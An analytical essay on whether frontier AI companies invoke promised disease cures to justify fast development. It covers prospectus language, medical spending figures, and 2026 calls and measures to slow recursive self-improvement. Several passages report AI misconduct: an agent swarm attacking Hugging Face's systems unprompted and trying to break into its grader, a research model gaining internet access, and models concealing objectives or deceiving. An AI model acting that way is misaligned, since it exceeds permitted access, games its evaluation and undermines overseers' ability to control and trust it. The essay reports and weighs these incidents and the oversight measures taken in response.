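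### What Anthropic tells investors about self-improvement

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage at which AI agents can build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

This is a commentator's summary, and Anthropic's own wording is often more guarded. For example, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company tells investors "we may be unable to train models that remain competitive" without enough computing power. That warning about losing to rivals concerns computing power, not self-improvement.

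Anthropic also told investors about a limit on its plans. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the amended prospectus of early November says the company doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control of development. So if "closing the loop" means full self-improvement, Anthropic has told investors it doesn't intend to do that without effective human oversight. Mowshowitz's reading is easier to defend if the phrase also covers Claude doing nearly all the work under human direction.

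The Future of Life Institute makes a harsher version of the claim. Its chair, Max Tegmark, writes that Anthropic's executives warn the public about uncontrollable systems while boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". The institute says that Anthropic has been building towards self-improvement "all along" and cites a leaked investor presentation from 2023 that advertised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".

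The presentation is weak evidence for this. TechCrunch, reporting on it at the time, linked the phrase to constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns partly from its own criticism of its answers. That would count as self-improvement only in the loosest sense companies use. The 2026 filings are better evidence, because Anthropic tells investors in them that its models already speed up its research and may soon do so dramatically.

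Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. In the same filings, Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour inside the company could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

If a model with a hidden flaw prepares the training data for its successor, or runs the tests that should catch the flaw, the successor could inherit the flaw and then do the same work for the next model. Anthropic says that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how aligned they are. Ortutay reports that the company also warns that AI could advance faster than it can test new models and make them safe. According to the November amendment, Anthropic has in the past noticed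 a large jump in its own research speed only after it had happened.

### The same investors hear about cures

Anthropic's seven founders also wrote a letter to investors, which the company quotes at the top of its web page for the offering. The founders write that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" if people manage it well. Constantin (2026), in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*, quotes a longer passage in which they expect AI to "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The founders also mention Anthropic's work with drug companies and the World Health Organization.

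The founders are explaining what an enormous investment is for, as Altman and Ellison did at the Stargate launch. The passage gives a reason to build, but a loose one, since it doesn't mention self-improvement or argue against delay.

Amodei was less careful in the video. In August 2026 he had said that "AI will cure cancer" had become a cliché, so he presumably knew that people might stop listening if he repeated it. That month he still said cures for most diseases were "within reach" in five to ten years. In November he told investors he thought cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in under ten years.

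These forecasts differ because a cure could be within reach once researchers have a promising drug and a good theory of why it works, while a disease is a relic only when hardly anybody has it any more, after the trials are over and the treatment has reached patients around the world. Given how long drug development takes, the second could easily come ten years after the first. The spoken promise was therefore bolder than the written one, and also better suited to a short clip.

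An account on X posted Amodei's prediction with the word "ACCELERATE" underneath, and the post had 2.45 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it. In those lines Amodei promised cures but said nothing about going faster; the call for speed came from the account. Some people evidently hear a promise of cures as a reason for speed, whether or not the speaker gives it as one.

### The reactions

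Lauterbach called the timetable impossible. Eli Lilly CEO Dave Ricks was milder, writing on X, "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely" (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*). Ricks called the map of biology "still largely a blank page" and expected progress to be steady and incremental. He is excited about using AI and his company could profit from it, so he has little reason to understate its potential. But as the head of a large drug company, he may also be slow to imagine a world that needs far fewer drugs.

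Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has dismissed such timetables as "complete BS", according to Shrivastav in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. Leiden said his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms and that none had independently produced a viable drug.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, wrote that the promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, and a jury convicted her of defrauding its investors. A journalist Marcus quotes asked how Amodei's claim differed from Holmes's, since she thought both used "can" to mean that something might one day be possible.

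Holmes misled investors about what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei was giving his opinion about the future, marked with "I think". His prediction may be badly wrong without being a lie. The comparison works better as a warning to investors, who in both cases heard a moving promise about health from somebody who wanted their money. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported a similar complaint from the biotech executive Rami Elghandour, who said that the setting reeked "of desperation".

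Anthropic can answer some of this. Amodei made his prediction conditional, saying that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". The founders wrote "potentially" and "if managed well". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that his 2024 essay counted its timeline from the arrival of powerful AI and set different goals for different diseases. For cancer, the goal stopped short of complete eradication. Since Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, "less than a decade" roughly matches his earlier timeline.

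That is a fair defence of his consistency. But investors who saw only the video would not have learned of the condition about powerful AI, on which the rest of the forecast depends.

### Why an unlikely cure can still raise money

Investors don't need to believe a promise in order to pay for it. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in 2026. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will transform medicine, and that Anthropic would then be worth $20 trillion. That chance alone is worth

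0.05 × $20 trillion = $1 trillion

which is more than the entire valuation, even though the investor thinks the promise is 95% likely to fail. If the chance is really 0.5%, it is worth only $100 billion. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities, so a vivid story could shift an investor from one to the other without any new facts.

Share prices also reflect a small chance of a huge benefit to the company much better than they reflect a small chance of extinction. Investors can lose only what they paid for their shares, and if AI killed everyone, the share price would no longer matter to anybody. The price therefore mostly reflects outcomes in which the stock market still exists.

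Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves describes a wider version of this process in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Ordinary hype concerns a product, and people find out within a few years whether it works. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation, and the promise depends on a long chain of uncertainties stretching into an undefined future. People can hardly check such a promise today, so it can keep attracting attention and investment for a long time. On this account, uncertainty helps the companies because it lets them tell stories about a future nobody can calculate, and venture capitalists are used to betting on stories that will mostly turn out false.

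The theory fits the promise of cures fairly well. Amodei gave a date, which makes his forecast easier to test than most, but investors will have bought and sold the shares many times before 2036. The theory fits self-improvement less well, because METR has roughly measured the acceleration at Anthropic and customers can see whether the next model is better. The paper is also a conceptual analysis, so it can explain why a promise might attract money but not show how much a particular promise attracted.

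The promise of curing disease may earn Anthropic little. Its third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, and almost 12,000 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past 12 months. Investors could justify a high price from those figures without considering medicine. Most chapters of the 42-minute video cover ordinary business matters such as products, computing and finances. Three feature customers: the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, a consultancy and an insurer.

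The promise probably matters more to a younger company like Recursive, whose investors have much less revenue to judge it by. It may also matter more as the investments grow. Customers can pay for the computing that serves them, but an investor asked to help fund $567 billion of computing has to imagine a market much larger than today's, and curing disease is one of the few things that might be worth that much.

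Anthropic's new shareholders won't control what the company does with their money. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the directors. This arrangement should make it easier for Anthropic to put safety or patients ahead of profit, but it also means that shareholders who invest in the hope of a cancer cure can't require the company to work on one.

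### Recruits and public permission

A promise of cures can also attract staff. Anthropic lists the loss of key employees among its risks, and many of the people it wants to hire are worried about AI. Anyone who thinks the technology might kill everyone needs a very good reason to help build it. Clune's first reason for doing so was the hope of curing all diseases.

Some researchers seem to believe the promise. TechSpot mentions a claim by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, that AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are so confident AI will cure cancer. This is an anecdote from an executive at another company, but any researcher who did start smoking for that reason believed the promise and was not just repeating a sales pitch.

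Warnings about AI can also attract recruits. The State of AI, a commentary site, describes an employee named Coxon who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Coxon later said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing. The site argues that talk of extinction has been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic because it sets the company apart from its rivals. If so, warnings and promises attract recruits in a similar way, by presenting the job as the most important in the world.

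The companies also need permission from the public. Voters can demand regulation, and towns can refuse to have data centres, which Anthropic counts among the risks to its business. In the video, Amodei says that society will trust a company to operate if it handles the risks well. He expects to earn that trust through safety and proposes to use it to develop cures.

Polls suggest that medicine is a good thing to promise because it is one of the few subjects on which the companies and a worried public want the same thing. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, about two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines.

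Wanting new medicines from AI does not make people want it developed faster. In a Gallup survey from the same year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Neither survey asked people to choose between an earlier cure and a safer one, and people might answer differently if a question named a disease that had killed someone in their family. On these figures, the promise may win the companies some goodwill, but it hasn't won them public support for faster development.

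### Belief, warnings and money

All this shows that the companies could benefit from promising cures, but it doesn't establish that this is why they promise them, and there is some evidence that it isn't.

A company that cared only about selling shares would not choose to frighten buyers. Anthropic devotes 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX devotes 38 of more than 250. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

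Securities law requires companies to disclose their risks, and disclosure can protect them if shareholders sue later, so the number of pages is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Mowshowitz even thinks that Anthropic plays the danger down to sound like a normal company, noting that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an everyday problem. But the leaders say much more alarming things when the law doesn't require them to. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade".

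Hubinger's estimate covers roughly the same decade in which Amodei expects the major diseases to disappear. A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people is 820 million expected deaths, while about 600 million people would die of all causes in ten ordinary years. Somebody who believes both men should want a slowdown if it would remove most of that risk, even if it meant giving up every cure. It is hard to see how statements like Hubinger's could be part of a plan to promote faster AI development. Amodei himself said in September that the industry should slow down.

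Anthropic has also given up business on principle, over an issue unrelated to medicine. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could drive other customers away.

The leaders also held these beliefs before they could use them to sell shares. Amodei already hoped to use AI against cancer when Pierson met him about 15 years ago. Hassabis's company began working on protein folding in 2016, long before chatbots made AI a huge business. Zuckerberg and Chan announced their philanthropy's goal of ending disease the same year. Anthropic was warning in 2023 that using AI for AI research could make catastrophic risks arrive sooner, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges even as it accuses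 the company of hypocrisy.

Large sums can still affect what sincere people say and how often they say it. AP estimates that each of Anthropic's founders could end up with as much as $28 billion, although they have pledged to give most of their wealth away. OpenAI plans its own share sale for 2027. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, predicted significant progress against disease within 12 to 18 months and said AI could eventually make death a choice.

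Money can also favour optimists without changing anybody's mind. Investors choose which founders to fund, and researchers choose whom to work for. If both prefer people who expect AI to cure all disease, those people will end up running the largest companies, even if all of them have believed it since graduate school. Amodei's and Hassabis's early optimism is therefore good evidence that they are sincere, but not that their forecasts are right. People who doubted that AI could end cancer had less reason to start these companies and would probably have found it harder to fund them.

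## How much money and computing goes to medicine

One might expect a company that sincerely believes AI will cure disease to spend a lot on medicine. The largest frontier companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, and their known medical projects cost far less. The actual gap is hard to measure because available breakdowns of their spending have no category for medicine.

### What the breakdowns leave out

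The best independent estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI estimates that R&D computing cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also estimates that about a tenth of the 2024 money paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, and the rest went to experiments, AI-generated training data and other research. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

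Epoch AI also estimated Anthropic's spending in 2025, using press reports of the company's own projections.

| Anthropic's spending in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for R&D | $4.1 billion | 42% |
| Computing for inference | $2.7 billion | 28% |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion | 30% |

The cost of medical computing counts as R&D when Anthropic trains Claude on biology problems and as inference when a drug company uses Claude to analyse a trial. Nobody can work out medicine's share from these figures, or separate coding from consumer products. Epoch can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses or count its biologists. The figures show that the companies' dedicated medical projects are small next to their total spending, but not that medicine gets little computing.

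### Isomorphic Labs

The best-funded of these projects is Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion. This brought the total from its three announced funding rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Alphabet supplied only part of the money, and Isomorphic hasn't spent much of it yet because most of it arrived in November.

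In February, Isomorphic Labs reported that its drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit proteins. It now also reports positive laboratory results on cancer and immune diseases. But when it made its November announcement, it was still preparing for its first human trials. Hassabis had said that AI-designed drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025. Quartz reported that the target had moved to the end of 2026, and that Hassabis told Bloomberg he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical tests. In May, BioSpace noted that the company hadn't yet disclosed any molecules.

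Five years without a human trial is not unusual for a new drug company. The delay still matters for the larger promise, because it is much easier to predict when a first trial will start than when disease will end.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or helping society cope with the risks of AI. In March 2026, OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across those two areas, as well as jobs and community programmes.

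At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend $25 billion. That is slow given that OpenAI's president expects significant progress against disease within 18 months. But the Foundation said it was still ramping up, and it started from a low base. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to AP figures repeated by Claw Times.

The Foundation's largest medical announcement with a published amount came in September, when *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. This is separate from the Foundation's first medical programme, AI for Alzheimer's, which began in April. Laboratories have probably received much less than $125 million so far, because the figure is for announced grants, not payments, and universities usually receive such money over several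 years.

ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reported that the University of North Carolina's cancer centre will receive $40 million, which is about a third of the $125 million. Personalised cancer vaccines teach the immune system to attack targets on the surface of a patient's tumour cells. Doctors currently predict those targets from the tumour's genes, because measuring them directly is difficult and expensive. The university will measure them directly across hundreds of tumours, along with how strongly patients' immune systems react. Another grant goes to CTD Commons, which will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs and publish them so that other companies don't repeat the same mistakes.

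OpenAI has also built at least one medical model. In August 2025, it reported on a small protein-design model it had made with the longevity company Retro Biosciences. The model redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, and in the laboratory the new versions produced markers of that change at over 50 times the level of the originals. Altman had invested $180 million of his own money in Retro, so both he and any future patients stood to gain from the result.

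### Anthropic's laboratory and pledges

Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had built its own laboratory for physical biology experiments and hoped to find treatments for rare diseases. The company also bought a biotech start-up for $400 million in stock, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026).

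The results so far come mostly from partners who use Claude. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that scientists used Claude Code to make components of a cancer therapy 70% smaller while raising cell activity tenfold. The cancer therapy result could matter much more to patients than faster document review, since paperwork takes up only a small part of a drug's development, but neither result is a treatment yet.

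Anthropic's largest pledges are not specifically for medicine. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion earlier this year, which would make those shares worth about $48 billion, nearly twice the OpenAI Foundation's commitment. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic's example of how it might use the fund is helping workers whom AI harms. It says it keeps applied biomedical research inside the company because the work also has "for-profit value".

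The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. If each of the seven ended up with $28 billion, the top of AP's estimate, their donations would total about $157 billion. A tenth of that would be more than twice what Isomorphic has raised. However, the founders would be giving shares whose price may fall, and AP doesn't report which causes they plan to support or when they will give.

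The next table leaves out these general pledges and compares the known sums with the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026.

| Medical project | Amount | How long it would pay for OpenAI's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-vaccine data at North Carolina | $40 million | 7 hours |
| All the Foundation's health-data grants | $125 million | 22 hours |
| Anthropic's biotech purchase | $400 million | 3 days |
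| Isomorphic's three funding rounds | $7.7 billion | 8 weeks |
| The Foundation's commitment, including AI resilience | $25 billion | 6 months |

### Altman and the video app

OpenAI launched Sora, a social media app for short AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the app as a bid for the attention of people who watch TikTok and YouTube. Earlier that month, Altman had suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing might cure cancer. A user on X complained that Altman had asked for $7 trillion and 10 gigawatts to cure cancer and was now launching AI videos.

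According to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*, Altman answered the next day that OpenAI does "mostly need the capital" to build AI that can do science, and that "almost all" of its research effort goes into AGI. He also said products let the company show people new technology and bring in resources for research. He argues that cures require AI that can do science, and that somebody has to pay for such AI because it is enormously expensive.

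OpenAI's history supports this. Altman said in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* that after GPT-3 the company needed a business, because billion-dollar models are hard to pay for "as a pure science experiment". ChatGPT became that business. Some former employees also say in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push* that ChatGPT helps fund research and spread the technology widely.

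But the argument justifies a product only if the product brings in more than it uses, and Sora probably didn't. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using significant computing power while all the frontier companies were short of it. Altman had warned that a shortage could force a choice between curing cancer and tutoring every student. By that reasoning, chips that made videos weren't available for either, so the complaint was fairer than his answer allowed. Axios says that OpenAI was giving priority to capital, chips and products for businesses, so closing Sora doesn't show that the company put cures first.

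### Would a sincere company spend differently?

These sums don't show whether the companies believe their own promises. A company that thought general AI was the best route to cures would put nearly all its money into general models and sell coding tools and chatbots to pay for them. It would do much the same if it cared only about profit.

Before seeing the spending, someone might think a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be using cures as advertising. If 90% of sincere companies and all insincere ones would spend this way, seeing the spending lowers the probability that the company is sincere only from 50% to 47%.

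The companies' defence is weaker where general AI would need something they could buy now. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining medical breakthroughs to come from pairing new models with "more observations of the world". If even a brilliant AI biologist will have to wait for data, and some datasets take years to collect, a company that expects such an AI soon should already be paying for them. Some of these datasets are cheap by the industry's standards. The North Carolina project costs as much as seven hours of OpenAI's computing, and a company mainly trying to cure disease would probably have paid for many more like it.

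The companies could reasonably reply that a company that diverted billions to tumour samples might fall behind its rivals and lose the revenue that pays for everything else. The OpenAI Foundation is also buying data, and Anthropic has built a laboratory. Their spending is consistent with a sincere hope of curing disease, but it suggests that this hope has little influence on how they spend each additional billion dollars.

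Higher medical spending wouldn't prove much about motive either, because companies can also profit from medicine. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) presents Anthropic's Claude Science product as both a way to speed up drug discovery and a potentially lucrative business. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told AP that the real test of a public benefit company comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

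The companies could help to settle the question by publishing figures, most simply the share of their staff, R&D computing and inference that goes to biomedical work, with a clear definition of what counts. That would replace guesses based on a few announced projects, but it wouldn't show whether general AI is the best route to cures. To test that, a company could compare each new general model, on unpublished laboratory problems, with specialised tools that cost as much to build and run. If the general models kept improving relative to the specialised tools, the companies' spending would look much more like a plan to cure disease.

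A company's sincerity about curing disease would be easiest to judge from decisions that cost it money. Every frontier company has had to ration its chips, so each could publish how often it gave a disease laboratory computing time ahead of customers who would have paid more.

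## When the companies themselves call for slowing down

In 2026 several frontier companies called for AI development to slow down. The most prominent call came from Amodei, who has promised as much from AI in medicine as anybody. These calls are the best evidence against the charge that AI companies use promised cures to justify going faster, because a company that promised cures only to excuse its speed would have little reason to ask anyone to slow it down. The strength of that evidence depends on what the companies offered to give up and what they have done since.

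### Anthropic's conditions in June

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. It set demanding conditions for using that option. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

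Anthropic expects checking compliance to be the hardest part. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment, and a developer who secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. The company cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but says such arrangements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

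Anthropic offered to slow down under conditions that it didn't think anyone could meet soon. It promised to help meet them by researching ways to verify a slowdown and organising talks with policymakers and other AI companies. It saw much less point in stopping alone. In the same month, Amodei also called for binding regulation, which would need only one government to act. He wanted it modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models.

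### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him saying that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he left because of recursive self-improvement. Coxon expected systems that could soon "revolutionize any field overnight", presumably including medicine, so doubt about what the technology could do was not his reason for leaving.

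Some people suspect that AI researchers' warnings are a form of advertising. Coxon had an unusually good answer, because he quit before he owned any shares in the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his first shares would have vested two months later. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't good evidence that his former employers were.

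Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the pace at which it makes AI models more capable. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

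The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He said similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

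His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
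3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several possible agreements that Amodei suggested for the third step, from easy to hard. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei compared this limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent, and argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

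Within days, Altman and Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. OpenAI also postponed its share sale until after 2026 while it continued that work. ABC News lists President Trump's pushback among the obstacles, along with competition and profit.

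### What the promised cures do in the essay

Amodei begins by writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. On its own, this first paragraph might suggest that he will argue for going faster.

But Amodei uses the benefits only as a reason to build AI at all. He writes that never building it would deprive humanity of them or leave AI to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". He argues for slowing down because even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This amounts to rejecting the argument that the lives lost to delay justify going faster. On the simple calculation, a two-year delay saves more lives than are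 lost by waiting if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise prevent every death. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so a delay that "greatly" reduced it would easily exceed that threshold.

Amodei's reasoning about timing resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have relevant behavior to study.

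Amodei (2026) gives the benefits a larger role in his follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again starts with his hope of treating disease, then calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, it has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The second is a fairly mild argument against delay, since he is writing about benefits in general and calls for a slowdown in the next sentence. Still, the head of Anthropic does cite AI's potential benefits to people when he rejects a pause.

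It also fits awkwardly with the June statement. Anthropic can want the option to pause without wanting to use it, and "infeasible" may only mean that nobody can yet verify a pause. But in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It is hard to see why Anthropic would do that if a pause were undesirable in itself.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the way these essays open, complaining that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but barely argues for it. This is a fair criticism of the essay's weakest part. A slower pace is enough if good management can make the risks "very small", as Amodei writes. Otherwise, the promised benefits don't justify the plan, because they depend on the same assumption.

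### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in November that it now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

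OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so a company can clearly pause alone when it sees a specific fault. But pausing to fix a fault doesn't mean a company plans to slow down its AI development. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and kept its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the evaluator METR now had employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

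Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would give that reason whether it wanted to slow the race or protect its lead, since published methods would speed up its rivals.

Outside access had already proved useful by showing that a public statement from Anthropic, though not false, was more reassuring than the private version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators.

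No slowdown was visible from outside the companies in November. On 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks and beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week or so later. Neither release broke a promise, since Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and work on both models had probably begun before he published the essay.

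### Fourteen days

Anthropic's first measures to deliberately slow its own research came with the second essay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) also reports, in *AI*, that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

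Amodei wants the law to go further, with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could lengthen substantially. He treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from routine AI coding to models that build their successors without human understanding. He intends the waiting period to separate the two.

How much would it slow anything? During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days sets the company back by

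W × (1 − 1/s)

days. Suppose that the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, the researchers get through what would have taken them a little over 9 days with the new one, so they lose almost 5 days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
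| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule is well designed in one respect, because it barely slows research while AI contributes little and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up. If each new model built the next one almost instantly, a 90-day wait would allow about four such steps a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26 and so would hardly limit the pace.

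Häggström (2026), the Swedish mathematician who calls acceleration abhorrent, does a similar calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The 14-day rule then gives humanity 84 more days. He compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and writes that Amodei proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85 when he ought to stop the car.

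Even 84 days overstates the delay from the waits, because progress continues during them. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the six waits would delay progress by 42 days. But Häggström's sum leaves out Anthropic's larger concession, the six-week delay to its next model. Researchers may recover some of that time by using it to prepare a better training run. Even so, the delay is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic accepted it without an agreement from its competitors. If delaying AI by six weeks delayed the end of all disease by six weeks, almost 7 million more people would die. Amodei ordered the delay, so he evidently doesn't think about it that way.

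### The sceptics' explanations

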